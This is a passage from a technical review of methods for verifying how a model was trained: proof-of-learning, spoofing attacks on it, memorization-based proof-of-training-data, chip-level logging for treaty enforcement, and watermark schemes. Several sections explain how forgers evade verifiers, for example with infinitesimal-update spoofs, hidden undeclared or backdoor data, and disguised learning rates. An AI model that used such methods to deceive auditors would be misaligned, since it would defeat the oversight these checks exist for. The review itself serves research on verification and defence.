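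Suliman and colleagues consider zero error too strict as a general rule, because the original hardware may not be available, so they measured the reproduction error of honest training. This error arises mainly because computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added slightly affects the result. GPU software picks whichever routine runs fastest at the time, and different routines add in different orders. For each of four models, Suliman and colleagues recomputed every recorded step ten times and noted the largest distance from the recorded weights. They did this for 32-bit numbers (float32) and for two less precise 16-bit formats that speed up training.

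| Model and data | Weights | Error, float32 | Error, float16 | Error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, tabular data | 1,601 | below 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | about 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | up to 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | below 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

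The error had no clear relation to model size. Batch size changed it by a factor of ten at most, and precision had a much larger effect.

When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error for every model in float32 and float16. In bfloat16 it was about 100 times as large. A verifier who knew the honest error would have rejected all of these forgeries. An earlier workshop paper, *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*, reached the same conclusion on several kinds of hardware.

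Replacing a single example is easier, since the rest of the batch stays the same. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the forging error was at most about ten times the honest error, and sometimes no larger. At higher precision it ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forging worked best when the model's loss on the example was already low, because such examples add little to the average gradient. Each pass over the data includes the example, so a forger also has to hide it early in training, when the loss is usually high and the forgery is most likely to show.

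This is consistent with Kong and colleagues' failure on outliers. The examples that are easiest to deny training on are those that changed the weights least, so the view that the same weights fit many histories is strongest for such examples.

For LeNet, Suliman and colleagues' results imply a forging error of at least 10⁻⁴ for a whole batch in float32, whereas Thudi and colleagues had reported about 10⁻⁶. Even the lower figure is a hundred times the honest error on a single type of GPU. But Suliman and colleagues measured honest errors of up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of GPU, even with the software set to add in a fixed order. A verifier who sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest trainer who used the other type of GPU, but raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ might let through a forgery as good as those Thudi and colleagues reported.

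With the fixed order and the same type of GPU, the honest error was exactly zero. A trainer who plans for it can therefore meet Baluta and colleagues' standard, provided the verifier has matching equipment. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, try to extend this to different types of GPU. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the weights need, rounds the results at intervals, and gives the verifier extra information for values that might otherwise round differently. If honest errors disappear, the verifier no longer has to tolerate small mismatches and can reject approximate forgeries.

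### Whether forged data look ordinary

Thudi and colleagues and Kong and colleagues built their batches from real training examples, so each example looks normal, but the error reveals the forgery. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues used an exact method to construct substitute batches of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with an error of around 10⁻⁷, which is hard to distinguish from the noise in honest training. But the method does not guarantee valid pixel values, so a verifier may be able to reject the images. Nobody knows an efficient way to find an exact forgery made of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible.

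They also searched exhaustively in very small cases, with four-pixel images, three classes and only a few permitted brightness levels. The largest search covered about 7.6 million batches. None of the searches found a second batch with the same gradient. This is only weak evidence about full-size images, which allow far more combinations.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. For a given example, they consider all the data points whose gradient is within ε of that example's gradient. For smooth loss functions, the volume of this set is at most a constant times

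ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r is the largest number of directions in which a data point can move with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound ten billion times smaller. With further assumptions about the data distribution, Dixit and colleagues turn this into a bound on the probability of drawing a suitable point at random. They infer that a forger would have to construct very unusual points, which an auditor could detect by comparing the claimed batches with the usual distribution of the data.

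The bound's constant depends on d, and for a fixed tolerance the bound can grow without limit as d increases, so it may be uninformative for high-dimensional data at the tolerances that verifiers use. Larger batches also make forgery easier. Replacing one example in a batch of 1,000 to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ is equivalent to forging that example alone to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The probability bound also assumes a smooth distribution, but real collections often contain duplicates and near-duplicates, which are ordinary data and make excellent substitutes.

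There is little direct evidence on any of this for language models, since the only text model that Suliman and colleagues tested has fewer than a million weights. Because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, a forger can't use the exact construction and has to search among real texts instead. Large batches and 16-bit training would make that search easier.

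## The view that history must be recorded during training

In the toy model, a trainer who has reached a final weight of 4.25 can easily find a false history that leads there, such as 6, 6, 4. If the trainer had to publish a hash of the data before the first step, finding a false history would be much harder, because they would not yet know the final weight unless they had secretly done the run beforehand. Supporters of this view therefore want the evidence recorded during training, before the trainer can fit it to the result.

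Jia and colleagues proposed the original scheme of this kind, proof-of-learning, in 2021. It addresses the fairly narrow problem of a thief who has a model's final weights and claims to have trained it. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief also knows the architecture, settings and whole dataset, but not the starting weights, batch order or random seeds. The thief succeeds by producing a transcript that the verifier accepts, using less computation than training the model would take.

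### What the trainer records

The trainer trains as usual and logs:

- the weights after every k steps;
- the index numbers of the examples in each batch;
- a signature of each batch, which is a hash of its data;
- the settings, such as the learning rate at each step and the optimizer.

The signatures prevent the trainer from inventing data later to fit the recorded weights. The trainer encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the signature with a timestamp. Someone who later steals the transcript can't claim to have published it first.

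Checkpoints take up most of the storage. A run of T steps that saves a checkpoint every k steps produces T/k of them, each as large as the model. Jia and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes over the data) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps. Saving the weights once per epoch, as many developers already do, produces 200 checkpoints instead of 78,000. Storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers halves the space. For a model with a billion weights, 200 such checkpoints would take up 400 gigabytes, and more with the optimizer's internal state.

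### How the verifier checks it

The verifier first uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether each layer's starting weights fit the random distribution that the trainer claims. In the experiments, at least one layer failed the test after an average of seven updates to one network and after a single update to another, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. A thief therefore can't pass off stolen weights as a random start. If training began from an earlier model, the verifier also needs a proof for that model.

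Next, the verifier chooses some segments of the run. For each one, they load the checkpoint W_t, repeat the next k steps with the recorded batches, and compare their result, W′_{t+k}, with the recorded W_{t+k}. The segment passes if

distance(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

The threshold δ must exceed the largest reproduction error of an honest run, or the verifier will reject honest trainers. It must also be below d_ref, the distance between two models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and batch orders. Jia and colleagues measured both quantities for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the reproduction error as a fraction of d_ref.

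| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the whole training run, even with the same starting weights and batches, produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one, so the verifier has to restart from recorded checkpoints. Repeating one epoch at a time still gave errors well below the distance between unrelated models (d_ref), so the checkpoints usually saved during training can be enough.

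However, long segments take a lot of computation to check. With one checkpoint per epoch, each segment is a whole epoch, so checking one segment per epoch means repeating all of the training. Shorter segments take less computation to check but need more storage. The verifier also sees a lot of the training data. By Jia and colleagues' formula, checking one step in each of the 200 epochs exposes about 40% of the examples, and checking one 12-step segment per epoch exposes more than 99%.

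### Why faking a record should be expensive

Jia and colleagues' first security argument is that randomness accumulates. They treat each training step as the ordinary update plus a little hardware noise, and assume the noise is independent and identically distributed across steps. Under this assumption, they prove that the entropy of the run, a measure of how many paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step adds h bits of entropy, T steps allow roughly 2^(hT) typical paths. A thief who retrains the model therefore has almost no chance of following the original path exactly, but any other transcript that passes verification would also do.

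The other argument concerns a thief who works backwards from the final weights. To undo one step, the thief has to solve the gradient-descent equation for the earlier weights, which also determine the gradient. There is no known formula for the solution, so the thief has to try candidates. Each attempt requires computing a gradient, which takes about as much computation as a training step, so undoing the whole run should take at least as much computation as training did. Jia and colleagues conjecture this for numerical equation-solving methods. They did prove that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, but that result is about the number of possible paths, not the computation needed to find one.

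The experiments support the conjecture. Undoing 50 steps of LeNet-5 took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. Larger backward steps would have reduced the computation, but their errors soon became too large. On the two ResNets, the reconstructed steps had errors of 0.048 and 0.016 of d_ref, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest training. These errors are still far below d_ref, so a verifier would reject the reconstructed steps only if δ were close to the honest error. The weights the reconstruction reached also failed the test for random initialization.

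None of this rules out methods that use less compute and neither retrain the model nor undo its training. Researchers later found ways to produce false transcripts with less compute than training takes.

### How many segments to check

Random checks of segments follow the same formula as spot-checks of data-centre records. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks miss all of them with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment rises quickly as the false share falls:

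| Share of segments that are false | Segments to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Random checks are therefore relatively cheap for long runs if a substantial share of the record is false.

A thief may need to fake only one segment, though. They can fine-tune the stolen model for one epoch to get a genuine record of the end of a run, and briefly train an unrelated model from random weights to get a genuine beginning. Joining the two records leaves a single false jump between them. In Jia and colleagues' setting, a verifier who checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

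Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the largest updates in each epoch. Genuine updates are usually small, because large ones would overshoot, whereas the jump between two unrelated models is about as large as d_ref. Checking only the largest update in each epoch finds the jump every time, with the same amount of computation. But a thief who knows how many updates the verifier will check can hide the jump by making that many genuine updates with a huge learning rate. Jia and colleagues suggest checking more updates, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy at intervals, since huge updates would probably reduce it.

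In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the sampling formula with experiments on networks of up to 500,000 weights. Their simulated cheater trained honestly for part of the run, then stopped and kept submitting the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier checked ten segments of 50 steps each. When 10% of the run was faked, the formula's upper limit on the share of false records that pass was 35%, and 31–49% passed, depending on the type of network. When 30% was faked, the limit was 3%, and 2–4% passed. When half was faked, none passed. The highest pass rate, 22 out of 45, was mostly due to chance, because in 21 of those cases the verifier drew no false segment. In the other case, the cheater had really computed the first 35 steps of a segment, and the verifier's tolerance was loose enough to accept it.

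The formula also requires that the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar protocol, the trainer publishes a hash covering the checkpoints before anyone draws the segments. Nguyen and colleagues warn against revealing a fixed number of draws one epoch at a time, because after the last draw the trainer can safely fake the rest of the run. The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Otherwise the trainer could record one run and submit the model from another.

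Liu and Sharma run the checks during training. Their program repeats about 1% of the updates, so the probability that 300 false updates would all go undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It also logs a fingerprint of the weights after every update, which makes it hard to swap in other weights between checks. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The fast version depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate the recording program, even though the program runs on the trainer's own machines.

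### Repeating a step exactly

Hardware noise is less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware, so they always round the same way. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They also made the random numbers depend only on a seed and a position, and kept the data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. Anyone can repeat a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and compare the result bit for bit. They published all the pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

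Even if training steps can be repeated exactly, a verifier who checks only a sample of them can miss a false one. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the entire run.

Training can be made exactly reproducible without becoming slower. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training in a 4-bit number format that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the trainer's GPU software unchanged. A verifier who knows which GPU the trainer used can reproduce that GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

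The entropy proof relies on noise at every step, so it doesn't apply when there is none. Jia and colleagues still expected removing the noise to help proof-of-learning. The verifier can then set δ to zero, and the thief still doesn't know the seeds or the batch order.

### Checking rules on large training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the idea to governments that want to enforce AI training rules on companies or each other. The rules could limit the total computing power, the kinds of data, the share of reinforcement learning, or the abilities of the resulting model. A government with a true transcript can check all of these.

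Under the proposal, software built into each AI chip would save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy where the developer can't change it. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy would contain only part of the weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and collect the hashes, so the proposal doesn't rely on the developer to decide which runs to report. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a transcript of a training run that produced the hashed weights. The verifier would repeat segments of that run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections, which would keep the developer's data and model secret.

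Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, so Shavit proposes tracking them from the factory. The same kind of sampling calculation gives the number of inspections needed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses some of them for a run as large as that of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Finishing in 30 days would take about 990 chips. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold evidence. Inspecting about 245 random chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence. For a run about four times as large, the number falls to about 63 a month. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world for runs of that larger size, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

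Inspectors who have a hash must still decide whether the developer's transcript is true. This is harder than in the original proof-of-learning, because the developer knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on faking one than the training itself cost. Shavit calls the problem "proof-of-training-transcript", and Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data is a later attempt to solve it. One safeguard is to have the chips log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, but this does not easily extend to forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its data as it trains. Another is for the verifier to keep some tests secret, so that the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass. Shavit leaves a provably secure protocol as an open problem.

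Later treaty proposals have kept the central idea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes rerunning training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It warns that a developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values, so the verifier has to inspect the code as well as run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that partial reruns can verify practically all properties of a training run if the developer gives the full transcript to a data centre that both sides trust. It rates weight logging on individual chips as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

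Some specialists would begin with the simpler task of checking that chips are only running permitted models and not training any. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that verifying training is probably harder, but notes that doing so would let some training continue under agreed limits. This is a considerable advantage, since developers and governments may be more willing to accept limits on training than a halt.

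### Models without a record

This approach cannot verify a model whose trainer kept no record or refuses to share it. Donaghy and colleagues regard even open-source models with published data and code as unverifiable in this sense, because of hardware noise. A developer who kept ordinary checkpoints without publishing hashes can still offer the checkpoints for reruns, but has had time to edit the training batches.

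Jia and colleagues acknowledge that proof-of-learning also cannot link a model to an imitation trained on its outputs. Shavit's system doesn't cover small training runs, consumer hardware or the many chips already sold without the necessary security features.

Shavit suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. That is reasonable if the law required the developer to keep a training transcript, but an author or a rival company investigating an existing model usually has no such law to rely on.

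## Whether a false training record can pass inspection

A trainer who hands over a transcript may have made it up. Jia and colleagues conjectured that a spoof, a false transcript that passes verification, would take at least as much computation to produce as training the model. Other researchers soon found spoofs of the original protocol that took less computation than training, and later work has tried to design checks that catch them.

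### The first spoofs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported the first false training records that could pass inspection. In their attack, a thief invents the checkpoints, then alters real training images very slightly until rerunning the training steps on them appears to confirm the checkpoints. This breaks the assumption that finding data to fit invented weights takes more computation than training. The attack works only if the verifier does not have the original dataset, because comparing the images with the originals would reveal the changes, even though they are invisible to the eye.

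One version of the attack trained a new model briefly and then tried to reach the stolen weights in a single step on an altered batch. It failed. After about as much computing time as honest training, its error on CIFAR-10 was 0.28 times the distance between two independently trained models (d_ref), compared with 0.03 times that distance for an honest transcript.

Another version of the attack placed neighbouring checkpoints closer together than the verifier's tolerance δ, so the altered images only had to leave the weights roughly where they were. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations per claimed step, so a fake run of 1,000 steps would need 31,000, compared with 78,000 for the real run. In their timings on CIFAR-10, fakes of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed and took less time than honest training. On CIFAR-100, the range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps.

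The next paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* by Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), came from a group that included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning. The group could not get the single-step version to work either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so altering an image gives little control over the update. This comparison is only suggestive, because a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values, more than the update.

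The other version of the attack worked for Fang and colleagues, but only with a loose tolerance. Zhang and colleagues had placed checkpoints 100 steps apart on CIFAR-100 and allowed an error of 0.1. The verifier chooses both numbers, and when Fang and colleagues made them ten times smaller, the attack failed. When they timed the published code, each adjustment to the images took as long as about 14 gradient computations, rather than three. At that rate, a 1,000-step fake would take nearly twice as much computation as the real run. A faster version, which alters all the batches between two checkpoints together, would still take less computation than training.

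### Exploiting the tolerance and the choice of checks

Fang and colleagues then found two attacks that need less computation and don't depend on unusual settings. The first, the "infinitesimal update attack", exploits the fixed tolerance δ. A fixed δ protects the verifier only if genuine training moves the weights much further than δ between checkpoints, and the protocol didn't guarantee this. The thief records checkpoints much closer together than δ and claims a learning rate so low that training on any data barely changes the weights. When the verifier reruns a segment, the weights hardly move, so the next checkpoint is within the tolerance.

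The thief can fake a training record without training anything. Faking an interval of 100 steps takes at most one forward pass (computing the model's outputs once), while honest training takes as much computation as about 300 forward passes. The spoof passed even when the verifier checked every update with a tolerance of only 0.008 of d_ref.

The second attack exploits the assumption that the largest updates represent the whole run. Jia and colleagues had foreseen that a thief might distract the verifier with large genuine updates. Fang and colleagues used this attack against a verifier who checked the five largest updates in each epoch. Those five were always genuine, so the verifier never checked the false ones. By their formula, the attack takes about a third of the computation of honest training if the transcript contains every step. A few random checks would have exposed the spoof, because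 nearly all of its other updates were false.

The tolerance can be fixed fairly simply by judging the error relative to the size of the update. Fang and colleagues suggest accepting a segment only if the recorded and recomputed updates differ by less than the size of the smaller one. In the infinitesimal attack, the recomputed update is close to zero, so the spoof fails. This rule stopped all the attacks they tested. Training that repeats bit for bit, as in Donaghy and colleagues' OPEN-1B, removes the need for a tolerance.

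### Why nobody can prove that a repair is enough

Stopping the known attacks doesn't rule out new ones, and Fang and colleagues argue that proving security would require solving open problems in learning theory. They also prove that each step has a smallest suitable tolerance for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept. But finding it requires knowing the distribution of hardware noise at that step, which varies with the weights, the settings and the machine. Nobody has an adequate model of that distribution.

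Proving that a verifier can check only a sample of the updates runs into a similar obstacle. A sample can replace a full check only if a false update anywhere in the run guarantees a false update in the sample. To choose such a sample, the verifier would need to know which updates the final weights depended on and how updates constrain one another. Researchers who study optimizers have not worked this out.

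A thief might still be able to use the final weights to find another valid run that ends at them, with less work than training. If a model's loss has a single minimum, every run that converges ends there. But a deep network's loss has many minima, and no theorem establishes whether knowing one of them makes it easier to find a run that reaches it.

Experiments suggest that any shortcut would be hard to find. Independently trained copies of ResNet-20 ended about 71 units apart on average, although each was only about 55 units from zero, so a thief is very unlikely to reach the stolen weights by luck. Fang and colleagues also tested whether a training step on any single image from the dataset would bring a new model closer to the stolen one. None did, whether the new model was freshly initialized or had trained for 200 epochs. Reordering the images is therefore unlikely to help, because a batch's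 update is the average of its images' updates. Inventing images didn't work either, because changes that brought the model closer to the stolen weights tended to increase its training loss.

The low-compute spoofs therefore contain steps that honest training would not have produced, and they succeed because the verifier's checks are too weak. They don't show that a thief can easily find a second genuine history for a stolen model. Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on cryptography, particularly commitments that make the thief choose all the data before submitting the transcript. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for them.

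### Proving which data produced the weights

The thief in these attacks wants to save computation, but a developer hiding forbidden data may not mind the cost. Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed for this situation, must therefore withstand any prover whose computation is feasible at all. The verifier should almost always accept an honest transcript and almost always reject one that names a different dataset. Choi and colleagues do not have a protocol that provably achieves this. They offer a set of tests, along with two requirements that a full solution would have to meet:

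- **Uniqueness:** the prover cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights if the prover trained on it honestly under the protocol's rules.
- **Faithfulness:** the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the claimed data could not have produced.

In the one-weight model, the false history 6, 6, 4 shows that more than one training history can produce the same final weight. A transcript that claims the data 2, 4, 6 but lists the checkpoints 0, 3, 4, 4.25 is unfaithful, because a step on 2 moves the weight from 0 to 1, not to 3.

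### Fixing the start and the order

For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues rely on their data-dependent seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, which allows several experiments on the same data. The last examples in the resulting order are left out of training and used as the validation set, so the prover cannot pick that set by hand.

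The prover can't tailor an altered image to a particular checkpoint, because the checkpoint now depends on the finished dataset. This also stops an owner from using forged batches to deny having trained on an example. A prover could get around the rule with data that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of their current values, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make such data.

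The prover could still try many seeds until one led to the desired final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for most deep networks. Swapping neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, equivalent arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to produce any of them. If the arrangements are far apart, the chance of reaching a particular one is negligible. The argument fails for linear models with one layer, where every start leads to almost the same weights.

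The prover must also have the data before training begins, though a developer who receives data in large instalments can compute a new seed for each one. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and neither does Shavit's advance logging of data hashes. This is a serious gap for language models, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning late in training.

### How memorization reveals the order

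The seed determines the order that the prover should have used. To test whether the checkpoints came from training in that order, Choi and colleagues measure how much better a model does on a training example than on the validation set:

M(d, W) = (average validation loss at W) − (loss on d at W)

This is the memorization score of example d at weights W. The verifier looks at how much it jumps over segment i, which ends at checkpoint Wᵢ:

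Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss is 3.20 on both d and the validation set before the segment. Afterwards, the loss is 3.08 on d and 3.18 on the validation set. The score rises from 0 to 0.10, so the jump is 0.10.

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web. Training took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the score for a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then gradually fell. When they computed the scores with a false data order, the pattern disappeared.

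The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of language models for which the research group EleutherAI published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. Lower learning rates weakened it towards the end of training. In the smaller model's last checkpoints, trained and untrained examples were hard to tell apart, but the billion-parameter model still showed a clear pattern.

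To check the order, the verifier samples examples from a segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order is false, each example has a 50% chance of being above the median, and the chance that 65 or more out of 100 are above it is only about 0.2%. Combining samples from all the segments strengthens the test, so the verifier needs only a few examples from each.

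### Estimating how much data the prover skipped

A prover may train on only part of the declared data, either to save computation or to make room for other data. The memorization jumps give an upper limit on the share of declared data that the prover could have skipped.

The verifier first finds a cut-off that only the lowest jumps in the validation set fall below, for example the lowest 10%. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them should also fall below it. Examples that the prover did use should rarely do so. Let F be the share of a group that falls below the cut-off, and κ the share of the segment that the prover skipped. Then

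F(segment) = (1 − κ) × F(used examples) + κ × F(validation set) ≥ κ × F(validation set)

and therefore

κ ≤ λ, where λ = F(segment) / F(validation set)

If 1% of the segment's examples are below the cut-off, λ is 0.1, and the prover skipped at most about 10% of the segment. If the prover skipped half, at least 5% of the examples should be below the cut-off, so λ should be at least 0.5.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by skipping 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment. Using a 1% sample of the data, λ consistently separated honest segments from those with missing data, even when little was missing. For the smallest Pythia model, λ was too high on honest segments to be a useful limit, but for the billion-parameter Pythia model it was about 0.05 even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. A high λ doesn't prove that the prover skipped data, because λ is only an upper limit on how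 much was skipped, so the verifier should rerun the segment to check.

### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false transcript with GPT-2:

| What the prover did | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined two unrelated runs after the ninth checkpoint | A large jump in the weights, and no memorization of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints by interpolating between the fifth and the last | No memorization peaks where they should be, even in a 1% sample |
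| Skipped part of a segment's data | A high λ |
| Added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | An unusually large weight change, and a mismatch when the verifier reran the segment |

The interpolated checkpoints could pass a check of the validation loss, because the prover can space them so that the loss curve looks normal. The prover could restore the memorization peaks by briefly training each one on the claimed data, but this would cause large extra weight changes that the verifier might notice.

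Choi and colleagues use a relative tolerance for reruns, following Fang and colleagues. They divide the error by the average size of the recorded and recomputed weight changes. An infinitesimal update spoof would give a ratio of about 2, because the recomputed change is nearly zero, which makes the error about as large as the recorded change and twice the average. They did not run the attacks that use altered data or chosen starting weights, because the seed should prevent those attacks.

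For a 1% sample, the memorization tests take about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The verifier computes the equivalent of four losses per sampled example, and each loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on that example (4 × 1% × ⅓). Rerunning one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 experiment would add another 5.6%, and the full protocol reruns every suspicious segment plus some random ones. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training closely enough.

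### What the tests miss

The tests are weakest against a developer who plans the deception before training. Such a developer can compute the seed from a clean dataset, then train on all of it in the required order while mixing in undeclared data. The memorization tests cannot detect the additions, because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared examples. Rerunning an affected segment can reveal them, as it did when Choi and colleagues added 1/32 more data to a segment for the smallest Pythia model. But if the developer adds a modest amount in only a few segments, the weight changes may look normal and random reruns will probably miss those segments.

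Combined attacks are harder to catch. If the developer skips some declared data to make room for the additions, the segment has the right number of examples and its weight change may not stand out. The verifier then has to rely on λ to flag it. Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer might secretly lower the learning rate to disguise a large change, and that several attacks together might defeat defences that stop each attack alone.

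The method therefore gives better evidence about the bulk of a training set than about any single item. It cannot yet detect small direct edits to the weights, a few examples that plant a backdoor, or copyright violations that involve small amounts of data. Catching every such change would require a record of each update, which Liu and Sharma's log is meant to provide.

### Ownership proofs that keep the data private

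Proof-of-training-data also requires the developer to show the verifier the data, weights and code. Later researchers have tried to require less disclosure in disputes about who trained a model. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) defeated an earlier scheme that examined six statistical properties of the checkpoints but not the data. Their forged record matched an honest one on five properties and looked more honest on the sixth.

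Their own scheme makes two assumptions. First, the thief cannot reach the stolen weights with less computation than the owner used, except with a training program that uses those weights as a target. Second, finding data that produce a chosen update takes more computation than running the training step, unless the program gives the same update for any data. From these assumptions, they prove that a thief who saves computation by manipulating the program produces checkpoints with less mutual information with the data than checkpoints from honest training have. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

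The verifier tests indirectly how much information the checkpoints contain about the real training data, because measuring this directly is impractical for so many weights. From the checkpoints and the training program, the verifier constructs a small set of synthetic images that would produce similar updates, then trains three new networks on them and measures their accuracy on real images. Honest checkpoints should yield more useful images because they contain more information about the real data. If several people claim the model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record leads to the highest accuracy.

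Chang and colleagues compared an honest record with seven forgeries for each of three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the largest synthetic sets, the honest record always had the highest accuracy. It was more accurate than the best forgery by 7–19% in relative terms on CIFAR-10, with 500 images, and by 17–41% on CIFAR-100, with 1,000 images. But with only 100 images on CIFAR-10, a forgery had the highest accuracy for all three networks. The most convincing forgeries usually came from training normally while pulling the weights towards the stolen model.

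The proof covers the mutual information, but only experiments support the claim that the image test detects the difference. The scheme also only ranks rival claims and has no standard for judging a single one, so the real owner has to take part. The synthetic images show whether the training data resembled a certain kind of data. That may be enough for an ownership dispute, but it cannot show that a developer didn't train on a particular book.

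*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also avoids rerunning the training. The trainer divides the run into stretches called shards and embeds a new watermark in the weights during each shard. The watermark is a string of 512 to 2,048 bits that someone with the right key can read. Its content and position come from a hash of the previous shard's final weights, the shard number, the trainer's identity and a secret number from the verifier. The trainer moves on to the next shard once at least 99% of the bits are readable.

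The verifier checks a shard by computing the expected watermark from the checkpoint at its start and comparing it with the actual watermark in the checkpoint at its end. The verifier also tests the model's accuracy on public data. Changing a checkpoint changes the watermark that the next one should contain, so a forger can't replace one part of the chain without redoing the parts after it.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these checks took 76 seconds, compared with 1,531 seconds for rerunning the training as in the original proof-of-learning. Across the image and text classifiers tested, verification took 1.3% to 12% of the time needed to train the model and create the proof. The watermarks had little effect on accuracy.

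Deng and colleagues report that forging a proof took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one. After an attacker retrained the whole model, 64–98% of the original watermark's bits could still be read correctly, compared with about 50% by guessing. But the researchers tested only two families of attack, and at the low end forging took only 10% more resources, so a slightly more efficient attack could eliminate the difference.

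PoLO's security argument is also economic. It counts an attack as failed if it costs at least as much as honest training, and it assumes a marketplace that refuses models without a valid watermark. It doesn't cover sales outside such marketplaces or theft by insiders. A government hiding a military model, or a company hiding illegal data, might pay four times the cost of training. Neither would need to forge anything, because the watermarks don't depend on which data the trainer declares. A developer could train on forbidden data from the first step and still produce a valid proof.

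## Whether cryptographic or hardware-backed proof works at scale

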